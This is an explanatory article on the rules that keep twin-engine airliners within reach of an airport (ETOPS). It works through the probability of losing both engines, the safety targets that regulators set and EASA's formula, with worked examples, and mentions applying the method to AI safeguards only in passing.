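# Estimating the risk that a twin-engine airliner loses both engines, and applying the method to AI safeguards

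## Why twin-engine airliners must stay within reach of an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly safely on one engine but can only glide if both stop. Aviation regulators therefore limit how far it may fly from an airport where it could land. The basic limit is usually 60 minutes' flying time, which airlines may exceed under rules called ETOPS (originally "extended-range operations by twins", now "extended operations"). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses the term EDTO. Part of the case for any particular limit is a short calculation of the chance of losing both engines, based on how often single engines stop in flight and how long an aircraft might have to fly on the other engine. The same form of calculation applies wherever harm requires two protections to fail, such as in AI systems with several safeguards.

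### A shutdown over the Pacific

DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS, describes United Airlines Flight 842, a Boeing 777 that left Auckland for Los Angeles on 17 March 2003. Over the ocean, the crew received warnings of low oil quantity and then high oil temperature in one engine. They throttled the engine back to idle, but the temperature kept rising, so they shut it down. This is an in-flight shutdown (IFSD), a term that also covers engines that stop by themselves. The nearest airport, Honolulu, was three hours away. After checking the weather there, the crew chose Kona, also in Hawaii, and flew against headwinds for 177 minutes on the remaining engine before landing safely. A failed bearing had caused the trouble.

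The flight to Kona was a diversion, which is a flight to an airport other than the planned destination because something has gone wrong. US rules leave the crew of a twin little discretion after an engine shutdown. *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, restates that the pilot should land at the nearest suitable airport. "Nearest" means nearest in time, and "suitable" means that weather and runway conditions permit a safe landing.

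On one engine the aircraft flies lower and slower than on two. If that engine also stops, the crew has very little time to land. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel over land and glided for 15 minutes to a former air base. A crew an hour into a 177-minute diversion across the Pacific would have had nowhere to glide to. In *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft*, a study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Simpson and Ausrotas (1987) call the loss of a single engine a common emergency. They say that losing both may count as catastrophic because a forced landing away from an airport would very probably kill people.

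Airlines plan for the shutdown of one engine, and crews can handle it. The flight's safety then depends on the second engine running for the diversion time, the hours needed to reach a usable airport. A regulator can reduce the risk that the second engine also fails before landing by keeping the diversion time short.

### The sixty-minute rule

In 1936 US regulators began requiring airlines to show that landing fields lay at least every 100 miles along a proposed route. By 1945, according to DeSantis, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an airport at normal cruising speed. In 1953 the Civil Air Regulations required aircraft with fewer than four engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at their cruising speed with one engine out. (DeSantis credits the FAA with this rule, but the FAA did not replace its predecessor until 1958.) The rule applied over deserts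 and mountains as well as over water, and the 60-minute figure is still used today.

According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, piston-engined twins of the time performed only marginally on one engine, and engines failed often. Pilots nicknamed Boeing's four-engine Stratocruiser "the Boeing trimotor" because it so often lost an engine. Piston engines also became less reliable as they grew more powerful, so an aircraft with four modest engines had more spares than a twin with two large ones, and each of its engines was less likely to fail.

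Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) says in *Extended Range Twin Operations (ETOPS)* (2002) that the choice of sixty minutes "is not arbitrary". It gives three reasons. An hour is about as long as the systems of most existing twins can support, it suits new aircraft whose engines have yet to prove themselves, and some countries already had it in their laws. The first two are sensible engineering reasons and the third is precedent, but none is based on a probability. ICAO had a rival figure, a recommended 90 minutes that also dates from 1953, but an ICAO study group found in 1983 that it had no rationale at all. The two figures were also not directly comparable, since ICAO measured its 90 minutes at the higher speed of an aircraft with all engines running.

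The early limits, in other words, were reasonable guesses. One can still work out what sort of risk they implied.

### The arithmetic of two failures

DeSantis reports that in 1952 aircraft piston engines failed on average once every 4,000 hours, a rate of 1/4,000, or 0.00025, failures per hour. The calculation below works only if these are engine hours (one engine running for one hour). A twin-engine airliner logs two engine hours in every flight hour.

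The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the length of time, called the exposure. When that number is far below one, it is also approximately the probability of a failure. A piston engine in 1952 had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and so about a 3 in 4,000 chance in any given three hours. The error in this approximation is negligible for a single hour, at about one part in 8,000, but it grows with the exposure. Over 4,000 hours the approximation would make failure certain, whereas at a constant rate about 37 per cent of engines would still be running.

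The last ingredient is independence. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged, and in that case the probability of both is the product of the two probabilities. If one engine stops for reasons of its own, the other is no more likely to stop than it was before. (Bad fuel in both tanks would break this condition.)

Now take a piston twin that is never more than an hour from an airport, and ask how often it would lose both engines.

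During one flight hour either engine may be the first to fail. Each has a chance of 1/4,000, so the chance of a first failure is 2/4,000, or 1 in 2,000. The crew diverts. In the worst position the rule allows, the surviving engine must run for another hour, and its chance of failing in that hour is 1/4,000. Multiplying the two steps gives

2 × (1/4,000 per hour)² × 1 hour = 1/8,000,000 per flight hour.

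DeSantis gives exactly this figure for 1952, one double failure per 8 million flight hours. He writes that double failures "occurred" at this rate, but the figure almost certainly comes from this multiplication, a step he doesn't show. Both the single-failure rate and the double-failure rate come from Boeing executives writing in the 1980s, who were arguing for longer flights by twins and had an interest in a strong contrast between piston and jet engines. That is no reason to reject the rates, but the second should not be treated as an observation. DeSantis also repeats an anecdote about a four-engine Lockheed Constellation that had five engine failures on one round trip across the North Atlantic. Independent failures at one per 4,000 hours would almost never produce such a trip, so either that aircraft's engines were much worse than average or their failures had something in common.

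A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, flies 500,000 hours a year in total. At a risk of 1 in 8 million per flight hour, the fleet would have one double engine failure every sixteen years on average. It would have about 4,000 single failures over the same period. The risk of a double failure is proportional to diversion time, so if the same fleet flew two hours from an airport instead of one, it would average one double failure every eight years.

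Boeing used the same reasoning to sell the 727, a three-engine jet that entered service in 1964. Its figures, again in DeSantis, put the probability of an engine shutdown at 1 in 450 for the piston-engined DC-6, 1 in 1,200 for the 707 and an expected 1 in 1,600 for the 727. The probability that two of the 727's engines would shut down for independent causes was 1 in 7.7 million. DeSantis attaches the first three figures to the engines, and read that way they do not lead to the last one. They do if 1 in 1,600 is the chance that any of the aircraft's three engines stops. Each engine then has a chance of 1 in 4,800. Three engines form three possible pairs, and

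3 × (1/4,800)² = 1/7,680,000,

which rounds to 1 in 7.7 million. Had 1 in 1,600 been the chance for each engine, the answer would have been about 1 in 850,000. The 707 supports the first reading. It had four engines, and a quarter of 1 in 1,200 is again 1 in 4,800. If that is right, Boeing expected the 727's engines to be exactly as reliable as the 707's, and the apparent improvement came entirely from having one engine fewer to go wrong.

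Unlike the piston figure, the 727 figure covers two shutdowns within the same stretch of flying, with no separate diversion hour. DeSantis does not state how long that stretch is. Two shutdowns were also much less serious on a 727, because it could still fly on its remaining engine.

### How the limit moved

In 1963 the FAA observed that a three-engine jet still has two working engines after one fails, and from 1964 it applied the 60-minute limit only to twins. Few operators minded, because twins of the period lacked the range to cross oceans. In 1977 the FAA made its first exception, letting Eastern Airlines fly the twin-engine Airbus A300 up to 75 minutes from an airport between New York and San Juan. The western Atlantic and the Caribbean had plenty of airports and mild weather.

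Boeing's 767, which entered service in 1982, could cross the Atlantic, and the rule now cost money. Boeing had first raised the matter with the FAA in 1980 and met little enthusiasm. Lynn Helms, who headed the agency until January 1984, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water. He later explained that his main concern was whether one engine could power the aircraft's electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing responded by adding generators and improving fire suppression in the cargo hold.

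In 1983 a representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association made a more basic complaint, arguing that statistics could not stand up to the "philosophic argument" that a twin on a long diversion is a single-engine passenger aircraft over water. Regulators did not permit single-engine passenger flights even over land. During the diversion, a twin is indeed as exposed per hour as a single-engine aircraft. But it flies on one engine only between the first failure and landing, so its overall risk is much lower. At the 1952 failure rate for piston engines, a single-engine aircraft would lose all thrust once in 4,000 flight hours and a twin under the 60-minute rule once in 8 million, which is 2,000 times less often.

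The first passenger flight under the new approach, a TWA 767 from Boston to Paris, took off on 1 February 1985 and was 75 minutes from an airport at its farthest point. That June, the FAA published the procedure for airlines to obtain approval for 120 minutes. In December 1988 it extended the maximum to 180 minutes, which opened the route from the US mainland to Hawaii. Approval for 180 minutes required an engine record of no more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, compared with about 0.05 for 120 minutes. The permitted shutdown rate fell as the exposure grew, as the multiplication suggests it should.

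Until 2007, all of this was guidance for obtaining exceptions to the 1953 rule. The FAA (2007) turned it into regulation and let twins obtain approval for routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. Previously, this was possible only in the North Pacific, under a limited 207-minute allowance. The FAA also extended ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes beyond 180 minutes. It included them because fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure also force diversions, and extra engines don't help with any of these. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), which the FAA still lists as active guidance, twins and larger aircraft divert at comparable rates across all causes.

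### Why regulators calculate instead of counting

Counting how often twin-engine airliners lost both engines in service would have been a slow but possible way to measure the risk for the 1952 fleet. It is not feasible for modern jets because the acceptable rate is so low. In 1985, the FAA asked whether the chance of losing thrust on both engines through independent design faults was one in a billion per hour or less. The imaginary fleet of 200 aircraft would need 2,000 years to fly a billion hours.

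Real fleets were smaller when regulators had to decide. By mid-1984 the 767 had accumulated 276,920 hours with Pratt & Whitney engines and 191,400 with General Electric engines. In 1987 an FAA official told the trade press that no combination of engine and airframe had yet reached a million engine hours.

Single shutdowns are much more common than double losses. The FAA judged that a meaningful assessment would normally need about 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet, which is 125,000 flight hours for a twin. At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, such a fleet would have had twelve or thirteen single shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate roughly and examine each cause closely. If the fleet just met the one-in-a-billion target, its chance of having had a double loss would be 1 in 8,000.

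A clean record at that stage is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose the true rate of double losses were one in a million flight hours, a thousand times worse than the target. A fleet with 125,000 flight hours would still have about a seven in eight chance of having had none. Waiting for better evidence would mean carrying passengers for decades without knowing the risk, and if it were too high, finding out only after an airliner had crashed into the sea.

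Regulators therefore track single-engine shutdowns, which happen often enough to measure, and estimate the risk of losing both engines by multiplication. The FAA treated the statistics as a complement to engineering judgement, and asked its specialists to examine every significant failure and confirm that the manufacturer had corrected the cause. A dozen shutdowns are enough for that kind of review, but they cannot provide direct evidence that the two engines fail independently, which the multiplication assumes.

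## Setting the acceptable risk and choosing the inputs

A regulator judges whether the calculated probability of losing both engines is low enough by comparing it with a safety target, the highest probability per flight hour that the regulator accepts for a given kind of accident. The calculation needs a shutdown rate, a diversion time and a flight time, each of which can be defined in several ways.

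### From the accident record to a target

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains its target in its guidance AMC 20-6, whose second revision is *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010). AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance". Manufacturers and airlines may use another method if the authorities accept it.

EASA starts from the fatal accident rate of modern jets, which was about 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour from all causes, or three in ten million hours. It reasons that twins on long routes should do at least as well as other aircraft of equivalent technology, so it adopts that rate as the overall target. It divides this target among the possible causes of a fatal accident and allots one hundredth to complete loss of thrust from independent causes. The target for that cause is therefore 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,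 or three in a billion hours, for diversion times up to 180 minutes.

For the imaginary fleet of 200 aircraft, flying 500,000 hours a year, the overall target allows one fatal accident about every seven years, and the thrust target allows one double engine loss about every 670 years. Real traffic is heavier, with Boeing counting some 1,000 ETOPS flights a day in the early 2000s, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. If those flights averaged eight hours, the target rate would mean one double loss from independent causes about every 114 years across the world's airlines.

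The accident rate used to set the target predates EASA's document, which attributes it only to "an early review". Britain's CAA used the same derivation and took its figure from "a recent six year period", without naming the years. The CAA's text is unchanged from its 1990 edition, so the six years must have ended by then. A target based on a past accident rate does not tighten as flying becomes safer. If the fatal accident rate halved, three in a billion would be one fiftieth of all fatal accidents instead of one hundredth.

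EASA's target is for fatal accidents, while the calculation gives the chance that both engines stop. Treating every double engine loss as a fatal accident is cautious, because some crews survive one. In March 2001, for example, a United Airlines 767 lost power in both engines while climbing away from Hawaii, and the crew restarted them and turned back.

### Why one hundredth?

EASA says it divided the total "in the proportions previously considered appropriate", and the CAA had used almost the same words. Neither agency says who considered them appropriate, or how it divided the other 99%.

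Part of a justification can be pieced together. EASA says that accidents involving the engines have mostly had causes other than two independent failures. It lists engines that burst and throw fragments through their casing, causes common to both engines, and crew errors after one engine has failed. All of these need room in the total, as do fires and everything else that can bring down an aircraft. Defense Daily, drawing on a report by the working group that prepared the American ETOPS rules, attributes only one diversion in four to an engine problem. (Diversions are not accidents, so this is only a rough guide to where the danger lies.)

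EASA also notes that most of the other causes are not specific to ETOPS. The risk of an independent double failure does grow with the diversion time, so a regulator who wants long diversions to add very little to the total risk has good reason to keep the share from independent failures small. But this argument would support a share of one thirtieth or one three-hundredth equally well.

EASA hints at another origin for the target of three in a billion when it explains why longer diversions need a stricter one. It says the figure "was based on engine IFSD rates that were higher" than those of modern engines, but a target derived purely from the accident record would not depend on shutdown rates. EASA may have been writing loosely and meant the maximum shutdown rate that follows from the target. Or regulators may have picked a share that the engines of the 1980s could meet. That would have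 been a reasonable way to begin, but EASA gives a different justification.

The calculation squares the shutdown rate, so the permitted rate rises with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to one fiftieth would raise the permitted rate by only about 41 per cent.

### Other targets

For diversion times above 180 minutes, EASA wants loss of all thrust from independent causes to be extremely improbable, which in certification means no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft approved for 180 minutes may carry a calculated risk of three in a billion per hour, so the limit tightens abruptly beyond that time. EASA chose the stricter target because twins had been doing better than the old one required, and keeping the old one for longer diversions would have allowed safety to slip from the level that airlines had achieved.

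The FAA's 1985 limit of one in a billion covered only independent design faults, meaning those in hardware or software. The agency set a looser limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for all independent causes, including operational ones such as poor maintenance.

These limits differ by a factor of ten, but the corresponding rates of single shutdowns differ by a factor of only 3.2 (the square root of ten). In a fleet that just met both limits, design faults would account for about a third of single shutdowns and operational causes for the rest.

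| Guidance | Independent causes covered | Limit per flight hour | Average interval for the 200-aircraft fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1985 | Design only | 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 years |
| FAA, 1985 | All | 10⁻⁸ | 200 years |
| CAA; EASA up to 180 minutes | All | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 670 years |
| EASA above 180 minutes | All | 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 years |

For all independent causes, the FAA's limit was thus about three times looser than the British one. The FAA said only that twins should be as safe as the three- and four-engine jets already flying such routes, and did not derive the limit from an accident rate. The 1985 pair is no longer current. The FAA reissued its circular in 1988, and *AC 120-42B* (2008) cancelled that version.

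### What counts as a shutdown

The shutdown rate, written λ, is the number of in-flight shutdowns per engine hour. EASA counts every shutdown from take-off decision speed, beyond which the crew is committed to taking off, until touchdown, whatever the cause. An internal failure, ice, a bird in the engine and a precautionary shutdown by the crew all count. So does briefly cycling the start control, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight.

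When calculating λ, EASA does not count an engine that stops and immediately relights automatically, or one that keeps running but fails to deliver the desired thrust. Airlines must still report both kinds of event.

Under this definition, an engine throttled back to idle does not count. If the oil temperature on United Flight 842 had settled once the engine was at idle, λ would not have included the event. Defense Daily criticized the American working group's report for this gap. It argued that crews who idle an engine can finish the flight as planned and the airline avoids a "hit" on its shutdown statistics, but the engine may later fail more violently.

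The agencies do not explain the omission, but one likely reason is that a shutdown is easy to identify, while crews reduce thrust for many reasons. An idling engine is also more useful than a stopped one, since it can still supply electricity and air for de-icing and cabin pressure. For this calculation, though, an aircraft with one engine at idle depends on the other for almost all its thrust. Defense Daily suggested also tracking a rate that includes these events. It called the practice "prevalent" but gave no numbers, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

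The FAA, the CAA and EASA all ask for data on some of the missing cases, those in which crews throttled back an engine, although the CAA excluded throttling required by operating procedures. Assessors can consider these events in their engineering judgement, but do not count them in λ.

In other respects the count is too high, because it includes shutdowns soon after take-off, when the departure airport is minutes away. EASA also states its limit in terms of independent causes, but its definition of a shutdown covers every cause, including those that could stop both engines.

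### Whose engines, and over what period

All three agencies use the world fleet's record for the particular combination of aircraft and engine, because one airline rarely has enough shutdowns to estimate a rate. Suppose an airline has ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, with a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. It would average 1.6 shutdowns a year, but about one year in five would have none and about as many would have three or more. Three shutdowns in a year would give a measured rate nearly twice the true one.

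A world average can hide an airline with poor maintenance. The FAA and the CAA therefore compare each applicant's record with the average and use judgement to decide whether a difference matters.

Even the world fleet can be small when an engine is new. EASA normally asks for 100,000 engine hours and twelve months of service for a new type, and 50,000 hours for a derivative. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine type would average two in its first 100,000 hours, with about a one in seven chance of none. EASA warns that a high early rate may reflect a single shutdown. It also says one event can justify corrective action even when the rate is within the limit.

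EASA tracks the rate as a twelve-month rolling average, which engineers update every quarter. In 1985 the FAA also looked at six-month and cumulative averages, and the CAA at three-month and cumulative ones. The agencies do not explain these choices, but an example shows the trade-off. If a fleet has had 20 shutdowns in a million engine hours, its rate is 0.02 per 1,000 hours. If its engines then deteriorate and it has eight shutdowns in 200,000 hours over the next year, the cumulative average rises only to 0.023, while the twelve-month average reaches 0.04. A three-month average would respond sooner, but it would cover only about two shutdowns, so chance alone could double it or bring it to zero. A twelve-month average also covers every season.

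For an approval, λ is partly a forecast. If a manufacturer has found the cause of several shutdowns and designed a fix, EASA's engineers estimate how much the fix will improve reliability and use the predicted rate. This makes sense if the fix works, but the λ behind an approval can then be lower than any rate yet observed. EASA can also approve an engine at its entry into service, before it has a service record. In that case, the manufacturer runs an engine through 3,000 start-stop cycles with its rotors deliberately unbalanced, along with three simulated diversions of the maximum length. This test is useful for exposing design faults, but it is far too short to measure a rate of one shutdown in 50,000 or 100,000 hours.

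### Different rates for the two engines

An overall λ averages the whole flight, but a long diversion begins in cruise, where engines are under less strain than during take-off and climb. EASA therefore gives the engine that fails first a cruise rate of half the overall rate. The surviving engine then has to work harder. EASA assigns it twice the overall rate, for running at maximum continuous thrust, the highest setting that an engine may hold without a time limit. With an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, the cruise rate is 0.005 and the maximum-continuous rate is 0.02. (Multiplying the two factors gives one, so together they leave the product of the two rates unchanged.)

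The factor of 0.5 implies that shutdowns are concentrated in the other parts of the flight. If an aircraft spends four-fifths of its time in cruise at half the average shutdown rate, cruise accounts for 40 per cent of shutdowns, and the remaining fifth of the flight accounts for 60 per cent, at three times the average rate. The American working group argued that maintenance errors also tend to show up early in a flight. Defense Daily countered with the case of a Malaysia Airlines 777 that lost oil from both engines hours into a flight in December 1999. One case does not disprove the tendency, but it shows that a slow leak can still affect both engines during cruise, even if the average shutdown rate there is low.

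EASA says both factors are based on ten years of manufacturers' data for large modern turbofans. The manufacturers presented them to the American working group and its European counterpart. EASA gives no engine hours, shutdown counts or margins of error, and the manufacturers had an interest in the outcome. The American group reported around the end of 2002, so much of the data probably comes from the 1990s.

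The factor of 2 has weaker support. EASA describes it as an estimate from "engine fleet analysis", and it would be extremely hard to measure directly. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one shutdown would be expected in 50,000 hours at maximum continuous thrust. If diversions last two hours on average, it would take 25,000 diversions after an engine shutdown to accumulate those hours. At an overall rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the fleet would need to fly 2.5 billion engine hours to produce that many diversions. The manufacturers may have used shutdowns during climb instead, when engines also run at high power, but EASA does not say so.

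In 1985 the FAA instead let its specialists apply a factor to the second engine's rate "if necessary", but gave no value. The specialists were to base the factor on the amount of data, its variability and any adverse trend. Such a factor would allow for uncertainty about λ, whereas EASA's allows for the second engine having to work harder.

EASA has since issued a third revision of AMC 20-6. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 21*, which marks every change, shows that EASA removed some criteria for flights outside ETOPS and tidied the wording. The targets, both factors and the worked example are the same as in 2010. In the passage on the manufacturers' data, EASA changed "the last ten years" to "the last 10 years", and it is now even less clear which years the passage means.

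### Diversion time and flight time

The diversion time, t, can refer to at least four quantities. EASA approves a maximum for the type of aircraft and its engines. The authority that oversees the airline approves a maximum for its operations. Each route has a longest diversion time, which may be well below either limit. Each route also has an average diversion time, taken over all the points where an engine might stop.

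The longest diversion can be much longer than the average one. On a six-hour crossing between two coastal airports with no airports in between, the time to the nearer airport rises from zero to three hours at the midpoint and then falls back to zero, ignoring the lower speed on one engine. The average is an hour and a half. If an engine is equally likely to stop at any moment of the crossing, using the average gives the correct risk for the whole flight, while using the three-hour maximum doubles it.

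In 1985 the FAA asked its specialists to consider both the maximum and the mean diversion time. It also required at least half of the extended-range part of any route to lie within 90 minutes of an adequate airport, so under its 120-minute limit the average over that part could not exceed 105 minutes. The CAA also told its assessors to consider the mean. EASA uses the maximum diversion time for engines. For the aircraft's other systems, its numerical analysis combines the maximum diversion time with the average flight time.

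The approved limits also assume still air. A 180-minute limit is actually a distance, the distance the aircraft flies in three hours on one engine. At 400 knots that is 1,200 nautical miles, which would take 206 minutes against a steady 50-knot headwind. The airline chooses the speed used to set the distance, subject to approval. The captain may fly a different speed on the day, and at a slower speed the same distance also takes longer than the nominal limit.

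For routes beyond 180 minutes, EASA requires the airline to use the day's wind forecast to confirm that a diversion would end at least 15 minutes before any time-limited equipment, including the cargo fire suppression system, reaches its limit. The approved diversion time, however, assumes still air, so a calculation that uses it understates the exposure of an aircraft flying into a headwind.

The flight time, T, runs from departure to the planned arrival. The target is a probability per flight hour, so the calculation divides the risk accumulated over a flight by T. The CAA used the intended duration in still air. EASA uses the longest planned flight, and its worked example is an extreme case in which an aircraft on a 20-hour flight loses an engine after ten hours and has to fly ten more before it can land.

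## Calculating the probability of losing both engines

The 1952 calculation for piston twins assumed the aircraft was always an hour from an airport, even just after take-off. EASA also multiplies the chances of two failures, but it allows for the time a flight spends near its departure and destination airports.

### Building the formula

A twin-engine airliner flies for T hours on a route where the longest diversion would last t hours. Either engine may fail first, so the chance of a first failure in any hour is twice the rate for one engine. For that rate, EASA uses the cruise shutdown rate, Cr.

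The number of hours to count is less obvious. The aircraft flies for T hours, but it cannot be t hours from an airport the whole way, because it starts at one airport and ends at another. On the worst route that the limit allows, the diversion time rises steadily from zero to t over the first t hours. It stays at t through the middle of the flight and falls back to zero over the last t hours. (This ignores the lower speed on one engine.)

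The diversion time averages t/2 during the opening and closing stretches, so their combined 2t hours carry the same risk as t hours at the full distance. The whole flight therefore carries the same risk as T − t hours at the full distance. On an eight-hour flight with a three-hour limit, the aircraft spends two hours at the full distance and six hours at an average diversion time of an hour and a half. Multiplying hours by diversion time gives 2 × 3 + 6 × 1.5 = 15, the same as for five hours at the full distance (5 × 3).

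EASA doesn't explain the term T − t, but its worked example suggests a simpler reading, in which the aircraft flies T − t hours on two engines and then t hours on one. The geometric reading gives the same number and also shows what kind of route the formula describes. The formula overstates the risk for most real routes because they pass closer to airports than this.

The surviving engine must then run for t hours at high thrust. EASA calls its shutdown rate Mr, so the chance that it fails before landing is Mr × t. Multiplying the two steps gives the probability for the whole flight, and dividing by T gives the average per flight hour, which is the unit of the safety target:

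p = 2 × Cr × (T − t) × Mr × t / T

Since Cr is half the overall shutdown rate λ and Mr is twice λ, Cr × Mr = λ² and the formula becomes

p = 2λ²t(1 − t/T)

When the flight is much longer than the diversion, the bracket is close to one and the formula reduces to 2λ²t, which gives the figure of one double failure in 8 million hours for piston twins.

### EASA's example

For EASA's 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion, λ is 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Cr is then 5 × 10⁻⁶ and Mr is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

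The chance of a first shutdown is

2 × (5 × 10⁻⁶) × 10 = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The chance that the other engine stops during the ten-hour diversion is

(2 × 10⁻⁵) × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

Multiplying these gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one flight in 50 million. Dividing by 20 hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is EASA's limit for diversion times above 180 minutes. The short version of the formula also gives 10⁻⁹ (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10 × 0.5).

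EASA presents this as the longest case anyone envisages, and concludes that a fleet that keeps its rate at 0.01 will meet the target on any flight. But the example leaves no margin, since a rate of 0.011 would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

### Checking the formula with an integral

One can check the example without using T − t. If the only airports are at the two ends of the route, the diversion time d(x) after x hours of flight is the time to the nearer end. This is x hours back to the origin during the first half of the flight, and T − x hours on to the destination during the second half.

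In a short interval dx, the chance of a first shutdown is 2 × Cr × dx. The chance that the other engine then fails before landing is Mr × d(x). Adding up these products over the flight gives

∫ 2 × Cr × Mr × d(x) dx = 2λ² × ∫ d(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = T.

Plotted against x, d(x) is a triangle with base T and height T/2, so its area is T²/4. The probability for the flight is therefore λ²T²/2, and the average per flight hour is

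p = λ²T/2

With λ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 20, this is again 10⁻⁹. The two methods agree because EASA's formula applies the maximum diversion time of ten hours to half the flight, while the integral covers the whole flight with an average diversion time of five hours.

The triangle also shows why the longest possible diversion on this flight is ten hours. At the midpoint both airports are ten hours away, and anywhere else one of them is closer. EASA's formula is therefore valid only when t is no more than half of T. Setting t to 15 hours on a 20-hour flight would make the longer diversion look safer, at 0.75 × 10⁻⁹, but no point on the route is 15 hours from both airports.

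These calculations assume that the aircraft flies as fast on one engine as on two. If it flew a fifth slower on one engine, every diversion would take a quarter longer. The diversion from the midpoint would take twelve and a half hours, and the risk would rise to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the target.

### A three-hour diversion

A more ordinary case is an eight-hour flight with a maximum diversion time of three hours and a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. Cr is then 10⁻⁵ and Mr is 4 × 10⁻⁵.

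The first shutdown has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 = 10⁻⁴. The second has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 3 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, and dividing by the flight's eight hours gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For the imaginary fleet of 200 aircraft, that means one double loss from independent causes about every 1,300 years.

This risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ is half of EASA's limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for diversion times up to 180 minutes, but one and a half times the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁹ for longer diversions. The same engines would therefore pass at 180 minutes and fail at 181, even though the risk barely changes.

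### The shutdown rate that a target permits

A regulator usually starts from the target and wants to know how reliable the engines must be. Rearranging the formula gives the highest permitted shutdown rate for a target p:

λ = √( p / [2t(1 − t/T)] )

The table applies this to EASA's two targets. The last column leaves out the factor (1 − t/T), which approaches 1 as the flight gets longer.

| Diversion time | Target per flight hour | Flight time | Permitted λ per 1,000 engine hours | Permitted λ, very long flight |
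|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 hours | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| 2 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 hours | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 3 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 hours | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 3 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 20 hours | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 5 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 20 hours | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 20 hours | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The piston engines of 1952 failed 0.25 times per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a twin on a long flight would meet the target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ only if it stayed within about 86 seconds of an airport.

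EASA publishes the permitted rates as two curves without listing their values, but the range of each chart allows a rough comparison with the formula. The chart for diversions above 180 minutes covers rates from 0.008 to 0.015 and diversion times from three to ten hours. For a 20-hour flight, the formula gives 0.014 at three hours and 0.010 at ten hours, both within the chart's range. Without the factor (1 − t/T), it would give 0.007 at ten hours, below the bottom of the chart. EASA says it bases the target rate on the maximum flight duration, so it probably used a flight time of about 20 hours for the whole curve.

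The chart for diversions up to 180 minutes covers rates from 0.020 to 0.040, all higher than any rate on the other chart, so the two curves cannot meet at 180 minutes. The formula produces the same gap because tightening the target by a factor of about three divides the permitted rate by about the square root of three. On a 20-hour flight, the permitted rate falls from 0.024 to 0.014.

### The missing ICAO expression

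For the curve up to 180 minutes, EASA used an expression from an ICAO working paper, AN-WP/5593, dated 15 February 1984, instead of its own formula. EASA cites the paper but does not print the expression.

Older guidance does not give the expression either. The CAA credits its curve to "an expression developed by ICAO", but does not state the expression or give the paper's number. The United Arab Emirates' General Civil Aviation Authority (GCAA) based its guidance, *Extended Range Operation with Two Engine Aeroplanes* (2005), on EASA's. It repeats the reference to the working paper and also leaves out the expression. The expression may survive in ICAO's archives or in another country's guidance.

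The omission seems to be normal practice. In *ETOPS IFSD Risk Calculator*, a European patent application from Boeing, Heinzerling (2012) counts about a dozen equations behind current rules. He says that regulators mostly do not quote them because they understand that the equations are only rough approximations, and that ICAO can supply them.

ICAO's missing expression may have been close to 2λ²t. At the target of 3 × 10⁻⁹, this simple formula gives a maximum rate of 0.039 at 60 minutes and 0.022 at 180 minutes, and these rates nearly span the chart's range of 0.020 to 0.040. This is weak evidence, because many other expressions would fit such a wide range.

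The CAA describes the permitted rate as covering shutdowns from all causes, while EASA describes it as covering only those from independent causes. An engine's shutdown rate from all causes is at least as high as its rate from independent causes alone, so if the curves are the same, the CAA's wording is stricter. Neither agency comments on the difference.

Regulators also have to turn a curve into a limit that airlines can use. Ebel (1999), in *Extended Range Operations with Two-Engined Aeroplanes*, reproduces part of a 1995 leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the group of European regulators that preceded EASA. Under the leaflet, the permitted diversion time could vary continuously with engine reliability, although regulators might need fixed steps for practical reasons. The group listed "continuous versus stepped approach" among the issues it still had to settle with the FAA, which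 used steps.

The FAA's steps can be put through the same formula. At its rate of about 0.05 for 120 minutes, 2λ²t gives

2 × (5 × 10⁻⁵)² × 2 = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,

which is exactly the FAA's 1985 limit for all independent causes. The match may be a coincidence. If the FAA had kept the same risk when it extended the maximum to 180 minutes, it could have permitted a rate of 0.041. It asked for 0.02 instead, which gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The longer approval therefore required engines good enough to reduce the calculated risk to about a quarter.

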